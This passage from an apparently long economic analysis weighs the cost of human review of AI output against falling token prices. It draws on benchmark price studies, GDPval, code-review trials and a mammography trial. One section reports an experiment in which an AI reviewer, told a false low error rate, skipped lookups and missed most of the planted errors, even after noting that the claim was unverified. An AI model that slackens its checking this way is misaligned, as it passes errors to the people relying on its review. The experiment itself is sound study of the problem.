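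The assumption about checking is also wrong for firms that only want to measure the error rate. Liang holds that meaningful verification means inspecting at least some fixed fraction of the output, and that learning how far to trust an AI takes experience in proportion to the work. That is right for catching individual mistakes, but 352 audits that find no errors support the same conclusion about the error rate in ten thousand similar decisions as in ten million. A firm that needs only this measurement can increase its volume without hiring more reviewers.

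Liang also considers long chains of steps, where one mistake ruins everything after it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch between checks at least 80% reliable, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, the formula gives an interval of 223 steps, so a tenfold fall in errors removes about nine checks out of ten. This is a much faster decline than the logarithmic one Liang describes.

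Liang describes the model as structurally identical to Amdahl's law, so the novel decisions limit how much faster the whole task can go. Lijo derives a similar limit from the time people spend giving instructions, waiting and checking. Both limits hold only while the process includes the human step. Instructions are hard to leave out, because an AI that isn't told what the customer wants produces the wrong thing. But a firm can skip the check whenever it chooses and still deliver the work, with its mistakes uncorrected.

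## Price records: how fast the machine cost of a decision falls

The refund example let computation get a hundred times cheaper. Whether that happens depends on two quantities, because AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long:

machine cost (c) = tokens used per decision × price per token

If the price per token falls tenfold and the system starts using ten times as many tokens, the decision costs the same as before.

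ITPro's *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (2026) reports that the LLM Token Expenditure Index passed $2 per million tokens in June 2026 and stood at $0.95 on 25 October. At $0.95, a refund decision that takes 2,000 tokens costs a fifth of a cent. The market research firm Gartner estimates that an AI agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, according to iAfrica's *What AI really costs after the pilot*. At 30 times as many tokens, the decision costs 5.7 cents, or 12 cents at $2 per million. Even at 12 cents, the clerk's $1.50 check would make up 93% of the total. For a decision this short, the bottom of the refund table roughly describes 2026, and further price falls can't change the review share much.

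### What a token costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measured how fast the token price of reaching various scores had fallen on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and Epoch doubted that the fastest falls, which were also the most recent, would persist. Stanford's AI Index tracked the price of a single score, the one GPT-3.5 had reached. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* gives the Index's figures as $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about 19-fold a year.

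Other methods give much slower falls. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. At the economy rate, prices fall only 44-fold in six years, so most of the 600-fold drop can't have come from a steady decline within one tier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, shows how much the measured fall in price depends on the method. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one measure of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell about 7% a year. At that rate, a refund company that never changed its model would wait 33 years for a tenfold fall. Zhu estimated that the price of a constant level of capability fell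 about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole difference came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but sold at similar prices. Half of the fall happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

The 40% estimate is more uncertain than its interval indicates. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers might have trained on the test questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it changed the distances between them, which the price estimate depends on. Across the combinations Zhu tried, the estimated fall ranged from 29% to 59% a year.

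Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, however few people buy it, whereas the Epoch and Stanford figures track the price of models that reach a given score. This difference explains only part of the gap, because the lowest price among the more capable models in Zhu's data also fell just 37% a year. Usage may explain more of it. A different version of the index, limited to 56 models with usage records from 2025, fell about 7-fold a year, and 21-fold when Zhu weighted the models by tokens sold.

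List prices also omit discounts. Spending records from Ramp, which manages business expenses, suggest that buyers are paying less per token. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says companies' AI spending has slowed while their token use has kept growing, mostly because competition between the largest AI developers has lowered prices.

### What a finished task costs

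Reasoning models can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question, because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for that model. They estimated how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main sample contains only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

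The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for PhD-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7-fold for competition mathematics and 4.7-fold for software repairs. The software estimate rests on 13 price records, and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that weren't the best value, the three rates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. A firm that doesn't look for the best-value model should expect rates closer to these.

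Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For these models, the cost of reaching a fixed score on the science and mathematics tests fell about 4.6-fold a year. They attribute roughly a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware. On the mathematics test, the cost fell faster across all models than across open-weight ones, possibly because profit margins were shrinking, which can't continue forever.

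Epoch AI's later work also counts tokens. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. The report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question when it scored 75% on a science test in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

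That pace slows as a capability ages. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later, which compound to falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold over a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that, if so, the cost of producing the answers may not be falling as fast as the price. The refund company pays the price, so this distinction matters to its decision about the clerk only because it helps predict how long the price will keep falling.

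Zhu also tried to estimate the trend in cost per completed task but couldn't establish even its direction. In logarithmic terms, one series rose 31% a year, another rose 79% and a third fell 48%, and all the intervals included zero. This is mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. Zhu therefore withdrew the per-task result in the paper's first version. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so they aren't evidence that tasks have stopped getting cheaper. But the evidence for a steep fall in cost per task comes almost entirely from benchmarks.

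The last column of the table converts each rate into the time a tenfold fall would take if the rate continued.

| Series | What it follows | Change per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Token price of the same model | 1.07-fold fall | 33 years |
| Zhu | Token price at constant capability | 1.7-fold fall | 4.5 years |
| Du | Token price of economy models | 1.9-fold fall | 3.7 years |
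| Epoch AI, first analysis | Token price at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold fall | 4 to 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall | 12 to 17 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold fall | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost of the best model available | 3- to 18-fold rise | None |

### Where the machine cost rises

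The last row covers buyers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record holder on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because each small improvement took much more computation than the last. If tokens get 10 times cheaper but a better answer takes 100 times as many, that answer costs 10 times as much. In their most extreme example, from December 2024, OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A three-minute human check of such an answer would have added 0.05% to the cost.

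Businesses that give AI longer jobs may see a milder version of this. Gartner predicted that token costs would fall 95% through 2030, but that the computing cost of each agentic workflow, a job an agent carries out in many steps, would rise more than fivefold through 2028. If a workflow costs $1 in computation today and gets one $1.50 check, review makes up 60% of the total cost. If the computation rises to $5, review falls to 23%. Gartner's figures are forecasts, and a longer workflow may contain more decisions to check, which would raise the review share.

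Firms' complaints about their AI bills are weaker evidence, because a bill can grow when a firm makes more decisions, even if each one costs less. In a survey by the software company Cloudera, 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs. A bill can also include labour costs. TechRadar's *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* describes a Capgemini survey of 500 senior executives in which human oversight and repeated work were among the expenses behind their worries.

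The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress depends on giving models more time to think, which adds a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI replied that these costs can be significant in the short run but doubted that they persist, because the price of any given capability falls so quickly. Both can be right, depending on the buyer. A shop that wants refunds decided as well as last year benefits from the falling price, while a law firm that needs the strongest argument available, because the other side will have it too, keeps paying for the newest capability.

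### Compared with the cost of a person

For longer jobs, the machine cost is easier to judge against the cost of having a person do the work. Suppose a market report takes an analyst ten hours at $30 an hour, and an AI system writes it for 3% of that, or $9. If a reviewer at the same rate needs one hour to check it, the review costs $30, or 77% of the total. If the price of computation then falls tenfold, that share rises to 97%.

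The 3% is an assumption, and the review share depends heavily on it. If computation started at 30% of the analyst's cost, review would start at 25% of the total and become the larger expense only after computation got three times cheaper. At 3%, a tenfold drop in the price of computation lowers the total only from $39 to $30.90. Both are far below the analyst's $300, so pressure to drop the reviewer has to come from a rival that sells unreviewed reports for $9 or 90 cents.

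The appeal of that rival, which has no reviewer, depends on how often the AI succeeds. A cheap system may complete a job only half the time. If the reviewer recognises every failure and the firm tries again each time, a usable report takes two attempts and two checks on average, and costs $78. Review is still 77% of that cost. The rival charges much less, but half of its reports are faulty. The $30 check is worth paying for if a faulty report costs the buyer more than $60.

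### The price of the last few errors

So far the comparison has taken the AI's accuracy as given, but a firm can also pay for more accuracy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates what a firm pays for accuracy in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Its cost curve comes from experiments in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a specific task. More data, more training and a larger model all reduce errors, but each addition helps less than the one before. Moving from good to near-perfect accuracy can therefore cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy.

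A more accurate model leaves less uncertainty for a person to resolve. The study then estimates how much working time this saves, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the combined cost of the AI and the remaining labor, which can mean no automation, partial automation or full automation.

A hypothetical example illustrates why automating part of the work often costs less than automating all or none of it. A firm pays people $100,000 a year to inspect photographs, and an AI system costs $1,000 divided by the fraction of the work it leaves to them.

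| Work left to people | Labor | AI cost | Total | Total if AI is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 | $50,200 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| 3% | $3,000 | $33,333 | $36,333 | $6,333 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $11,000 |

The firm first leaves people a tenth of the work, and labor is half of its total cost. When AI gets ten times cheaper, the firm leaves people about 3% of the work, but labor is still about half of the total cost because the firm spends part of what it saves on better AI. This is closer to selective review than to the refund clerk's fixed three-minute check.

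To apply the model, the study combined 420 image-related tasks from a US government database with a survey of 3,778 workers and experts, who stated how accurately each task had to be done. For a single firm, automation was worth its cost on tasks that made up about 11% of the pay for all these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

That result depends on scale. When many firms share one system, they share the cost of building it, so more tasks are worth automating and the best system leaves people only a small part of the work. In the table, a vendor serving a hundred such firms for the same AI cost would leave people 1% of the work instead of 10%. Partial automation is therefore a safer prediction for a specialised task inside one company than for a service sold to thousands.

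The study measured computer vision and extends its conclusion to language models by analogy, because they too show diminishing returns. The price records complicate the analogy, because the cost of high performance has fallen fastest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Even if cost rises steeply with performance at one date, the cost of every level of performance can still fall by the next. But a high score on a hard test still falls well short of the accuracy a firm would need to stop checking loans or diagnoses.

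### Decisions for which the premise holds

The machine cost falls towards zero most reliably for short decisions of constant difficulty, such as refund claims, checks of product photographs or the sorting of customer messages. For these, the buyer wants the same quality next year and can switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. Most of the fall comes from new models, though, and a firm that makes unchecked decisions has to measure each new model's error rate before relying on it. At the earlier figures of 280 clean audits and $1.50 a check, this costs $420 per switch. If the switch lowers the machine cost from 1.5 cents to 0.15 cents a claim, the firm recovers the $420 after about 31,000 claims. A small shop might reasonably keep its old model, and its machine cost would then hardly fall.

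The premise that AI decisions get cheaper is weakest for open-ended work in which buyers compete on quality, such as litigation, research or complex software. The machine cost of this work can rise for years, so the review share can fall even if reviewers work as long as before. Specialised tasks that require near-perfect accuracy are another exception, at least at low volumes, because the firm pays mainly to build the system and has few decisions to spread that cost over.

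## Experiments on how long review takes and whether tools shorten it

When a person reviews a short, routine AI decision, nearly all the cost is the reviewer's time, because computation already costs so little. The refund example assumed that review always takes three minutes. Researchers have timed people checking AI work, and a few have tested software meant to speed them up. Time saved has to be judged alongside the number of errors caught, because a reviewer who finishes sooner but misses more mistakes isn't cheaper.

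### What review does to a hundredfold speedup

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with professionals on realistic assignments, such as sales presentations, care schedules and engineering drawings. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

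OpenAI said its best models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, that comparison counts only the model's running time and usage fees.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens when an expert checks the work. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at median wages. Assessing an AI's output took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86. In the simplest workflow, the expert requests one draft, assesses it, and does the whole job by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If w is the fraction of drafts that beat the professional's work, then:

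expected time = drafting time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the job by hand

GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the comparisons. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft and, when it isn't good enough, 404 minutes doing the job by hand, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, the expected time is about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast.

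In the table, the machine cost is the $361 divided by the published cost ratio for each model.

| Model | Drafts that win | Machine cost per draft | Review share | Speedup, model alone | Speedup with review, one draft | Speedup with review, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 99.9% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 99.7% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
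| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 99.1% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 99.1% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The review share is above 99% in every row, even though these jobs take a professional most of a day. The machine cost rose elevenfold from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the review share hardly changed. GPT-4o drafted fastest, but using it wasted time because the expert reviewed every draft and then redid seven out of eight. The gain from the later models came from better drafts rather than faster or cheaper ones.

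A firm that skipped the $86 review would save almost the whole cost of an accepted draft, but it would also deliver some very bad work. When a second group of experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost their comparisons, they judged about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losing outputs were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the comparisons, roughly 2% of all its outputs were catastrophic. A review that caught all of them would pay for itself on those cases alone if each catastrophe cost more than about $4,700. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out such mistakes.

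### How firm the 109 minutes are

The 109 minutes come from software that timed the graders. The graders ranked at least two pieces of work and wrote detailed justifications, which takes longer than approving one draft. They were also new to each task, whereas a manager who ordered the work already knows what it is for. Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get faster as professionals become used to a task.

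Other features of the study make the figure too low. A grader can prefer one report to another without checking every number, and the estimate leaves out the time spent writing instructions for the AI. Review was also less reliable than the formula assumes. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and the second expert thought the AI's work was better in 23% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs.

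In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo questions another assumption, that a rejected draft is worthless and the expert has to start over. If rejected drafts took no time to fix, the job would take 113.5 minutes and the speedup would be 3.56. The true speedup for GPT-5 in this workflow is therefore between 1.12 and about 3.6, assuming the 109 minutes are right. The upper limit doesn't depend on how good the drafts are, because the expert still reads each one.

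Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7, while halving the review time would raise it to 6.8. A buyer who wants reviewed work sooner has much more to gain from a tool that speeds up review than from a faster AI.

### Later models

The published speedups with review cover only the four OpenAI models in the table. Patwardhan and colleagues couldn't obtain cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok, and their later conference version repeats the same four rows.

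Quality scores have risen substantially since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with professionals, at more than 11 times their speed and less than 1% of their cost. The speed and cost ratios again describe the model working alone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

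The one-draft formula gives a rough estimate of the speedup at these scores. If GPT-5.2 takes 37 minutes per draft, the longest that OpenAI's claim allows, and review still takes 109 minutes, the speedup is about 1.5. With the same drafting and review times, it is just under 2 at GPT-5.5's score and would be 2.8 for a model that always won. That maximum is lower than GPT-5's because the drafts take longer.

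Nobody has published a new measurement of the 109-minute checking time for these models, and it could now be longer or shorter. A clean, well-organised report is quicker to read, but the mistakes left in it may be harder to find. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, the business school professor Ethan Mollick did a similar calculation for GPT-5.2. He assumed a 72% success rate and one hour of checking, and estimated that trying the AI first would save about three hours on a seven-hour task. With 109 minutes of checking, the saving drops to a little over two hours.

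### Trials of tools for code review

At most software companies, a colleague reads each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. Companies log when these reviews start and end, so they are easy to study.

*DeputyDev* (2025) describes an AI assistant that comments on pull requests to help human reviewers. Its developers ran a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers and found significantly shorter reviews, both per pull request and per line of code. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) evidently reports the same experiment, in which average review time fell 23% per pull request and 40% per line.

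The larger of those two percentages is nearly twice the smaller. One possible reason is that engineers with the assistant submitted longer pull requests. Another is that an average of per-line times gives great weight to very short changes, for which a few seconds make a large difference. The developers were also testing their own product. A review's duration may include hours when the pull request sat waiting, so it can fall without reviewers spending less time on the code.

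Review times alone can't show whether reviewers caught as many bugs with a tool as without one. An assistant that comments first may point out a mistake the reviewer would have missed, or lead her to assume that everything it didn't mention is fine.

A trial at Meta found that AI help can lengthen review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) tests a system that drafts a patch to address a reviewer's comment. For five weeks in late 2024, Meta showed the patches on a random subset of code changes. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at those changes than at the others (p = 0.029). Total time in review, including the author's fixes, was 3% longer, which could be chance (p = 0.095).

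Engineers explained that they felt obliged to vet every AI patch before accepting the change. When Meta showed the patches only to the code's author and collapsed them on the reviewer's screen, review time returned to its original level but didn't drop below it.

AI can also create work for people after the review. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomized study in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some of them. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that, on the 230 tasks where this time was recorded, developers spent 14.9 minutes fixing their code after review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. This is weak evidence, because the difference isn't statistically significant and the tools date from early 2025. A firm that timed only the reviewer would not count this work.

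### A trial that counted the misses

Breast cancer screening gives better evidence because doctors eventually learn about many cancers reviewers missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard procedure or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

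Hernström and colleagues reported the main detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a difference of 44%. They found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The false alarm rates were almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

The final results, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2026, cover cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, some of which the readers had overlooked. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial was designed to rule out a substantially worse result with AI, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

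Human work fell by almost half while detection improved, whereas critics of faster review expect detection to get worse. This is the strongest evidence that minutes per decision aren't fixed. The reduction came from dropping most of the second readings. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so it doesn't show that AI makes reviewers faster, and a radiologist may have taken as long as ever over each image.

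That kind of saving has a limit. Radiologists made an average of 2.07 readings per woman in the standard group and 1.15 in the AI group. The average can't fall below one while a person must read every mammogram, so the trial has already achieved most of the possible reduction. Any large further saving would require AI to clear some mammograms alone. The refund company already has a single reviewer per decision, which is where the Swedish programme is heading, so it has no second reading to cut.

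### When people or machines check too little

Less time per decision can also mean less checking. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which management consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. The consultants were using AI to answer a question, not reviewing a finished decision, but they had to judge whether the AI's advice was sound.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
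|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The group that received extra guidance was the fastest and the least accurate. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took the equivalent of less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. He doesn't claim to know why the consultants did worse. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much or judged that an experiment wasn't worth careful checking.

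To separate trust from other causes, an experimenter has to control the error rate and what the reviewer believes about it. Lijo did this with AI reviewers. Each draft was a one-page brief with nine figures about three companies, and the correct answers came from official financial filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the sources for one figure at a time. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and an uncaught error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5%.

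In the main test, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures, made no lookups on 29 drafts, and missed 9 of the 12 planted errors, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in uncaught errors.

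All the harm came from the reviewer making less effort. Whenever it looked up a source that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. Warning it to treat the 3% claim as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer noted that the claim was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one AI model, so it gives no direct evidence about people, as Lijo emphasises. The model's costs were written into its instructions, and the planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A refund clerk doesn't usually do arithmetic on such costs, and she may check a case because her supervisor is watching or because it looks odd. The result is more relevant to firms that replace the clerk with an AI checker, since they would have to tell it how much to check.

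In another of Lijo's tests, AI review had no benefit. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model than Sonnet, drafted 20 briefs, and Sonnet checked every line, but the drafts had no errors to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long.

Patwardhan and colleagues tried a different substitute for a human reviewer, an automated grader trained for GDPval. It agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, close to the 71% on which experts agreed with each other. But judging which of two reports is better is easier than finding a wrong number in one. The conference version also warns that AI models often favour their own responses.

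### Measured savings against falling prices

A reviewer tool keeps review's share of cost constant only if it cuts the reviewer's time by the same factor as the machine cost falls. The next table applies the measured changes in review time to the refund clerk's three-minute check, after the machine cost falls tenfold from $1.50 to 15 cents. The table is only an illustration, because the changes were measured on code and mammograms, not refunds.

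| Measured change in human work | Length of the check | Review share | Saving from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 3 min | 91% | $1.50 |
| Meta's patches, visible to reviewers: up 5.5% | 3 min 10 s | 91% | $1.58 |
| DeputyDev, per pull request: down 23% | 2 min 18 s | 88% | $1.15 |
| DeputyDev, per line: down 40% | 1 min 48 s | 86% | $0.90 |
| MASAI, readings: down 44% | 1 min 40 s | 85% | $0.84 |
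| Needed for a 50% share: down 90% | 18 s | 50% | $0.15 |

None of the tools comes near the last row. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the decline would cancel a 40% time saving in under three months. To keep up, the clerk would have to finish in 14 seconds after one year and in one second after two. Zhu estimates a much slower decline, with the token price of constant capability falling 40% a year. At that rate, the same time saving would hold the review share steady for a year. For a company that never changed its model, it would last about seven years. Reviewers gained these savings once, when they got the tool, and no trial has followed reviewers through several generations of tools to see whether the savings continue.

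The last column matters more to the clerk's job. At three minutes, her check costs the firm $1.50 and saves it $1.12, so the firm gains by dismissing her. Keeping her becomes worthwhile if a tool cuts her time by more than about 25%. With the 23% saving, her check still costs 3 cents more than it saves. With the 40% saving, it saves 22 cents more than it costs, so the firm keeps her even though review is 86% of its costs.

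The tool also costs money. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 proposed code changes at three levels of effort each. Each model's 270 reviews cost $23.30 (8.6 cents each) with Opus, the most expensive model, $8.77 (3.2 cents) with Sonnet and $1.23 (0.5 cents) with Haiku. If an AI refund check cost as much as an Opus code review, it would reduce the clerk's 22-cent margin to about 13 cents. That charge should shrink as computation gets cheaper, unlike her wage.

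If buyers respond to the ratio of the two prices, most would still choose the rival. At a price elasticity of 2, the 40% saving would raise the reviewed firm's sales from 1/121 of its rival's to about 1/49. If buyers respond to the dollar difference instead, the saving would raise its sales from 0.22 to 0.41 times the rival's.

All of this assumes she catches as many mistakes as before. At 1 minute 48 seconds, and ignoring the cost of the tool, her check covers its cost only if she still finds at least 56% of the errors, compared with the 70% she found in three minutes. The MASAI readers easily met this kind of requirement, because they caught more cancers with fewer readings. The shorter code reviews may have met it too, but review times don't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

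## What companies that run AI at scale do with human review

In the trials of reviewer tools, the largest cut in human work was 44%, which lets the same people handle about 1.8 times as many cases. Code output at some software companies has grown by much more than that because AI now writes most of the code. Their records show how review changes when there is more code than reviewers can handle, and whether the cost of reviewers explains the change.

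### A company that tripled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

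Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure, which counts only merged changes and includes engineers who merged none that month, rose 2.31-fold.

| | Before the increase | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes labelled as written by AI | near 0% | about 90% |
| Total changes (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
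| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no other person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. But the total number of changes tripled, so people still reviewed more than twice as many as before. The weak-link models predict this combination of more reviews and a smaller share reviewed.

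The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read some of those changes carefully before approving them, but the logs don't show which ones.

Human review didn't get faster. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company's overall times improved after 2025 because more changes bypassed the human review queue. Near the end of the study, the company began sending some changes to AI reviewers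 that could approve them automatically.

### Whether the reviewer's cost was the reason

The company's spending doesn't fit the cost-share argument. Its monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per change. If a review takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, it costs $22.50, and review fell from 93% to 54% of the combined cost of AI and review. The wage and the minutes are illustrative, but the share would have fallen for any fixed review cost. Part of the increase in spending probably came from developers switching from Cursor, another AI tool, whose cost the figures omit.

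The company therefore reduced its review coverage while review was becoming a smaller part of its costs. A shortage of reviewers' time fits the record better than cost does, since the number of changes grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. The target may have added to the pressure. A change doesn't count as merged while it waits for a reviewer, so engineers who wanted to meet the target had a reason to approve one another's work quickly. He and colleagues didn't test whether the target contributed to the fall in review.

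They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one didn't rise, and developers who made AI-labelled changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures could miss a real decline. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and a human reviewer catches 70% of faults, as in the refund example. Lowering coverage from 89% to 68% would raise the share of faulty changes after review from about 0.75% to 1.05%. An increase that small is hard to see in counts of reversals, but with three times as many changes, the company would ship more than four times as many faults. AI reviewers may have caught some of them.

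This is one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, where AI helps most. He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper limit for the industry. Review might also have fallen more there than at most companies, because companies with less new code have less to review.

### Wider records of code review

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. In most quarters, people reviewed a smaller share of changes with traces of AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it.

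Review was lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of the fleet operators' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024, when the analysis had not yet detected any AI use. The low 50% starting point suggests that some of these contributors worked with little review even without AI, so the difference between them and everyone else overstates the effect of the agents.

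Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code from AI tools reaches users. In a sample of more than 100,000 people, they compared developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI coding tools, developers saved 180% more sets of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

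One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human work that follows it is 0.25. In the earlier weak-link calculation, that value would raise review's share of cost to 97%. The number of checks would nearly double, but only 32 of every 100 AI decisions would get one. The estimate covers all human work after the code is written, though, so it is only a rough guide to review.

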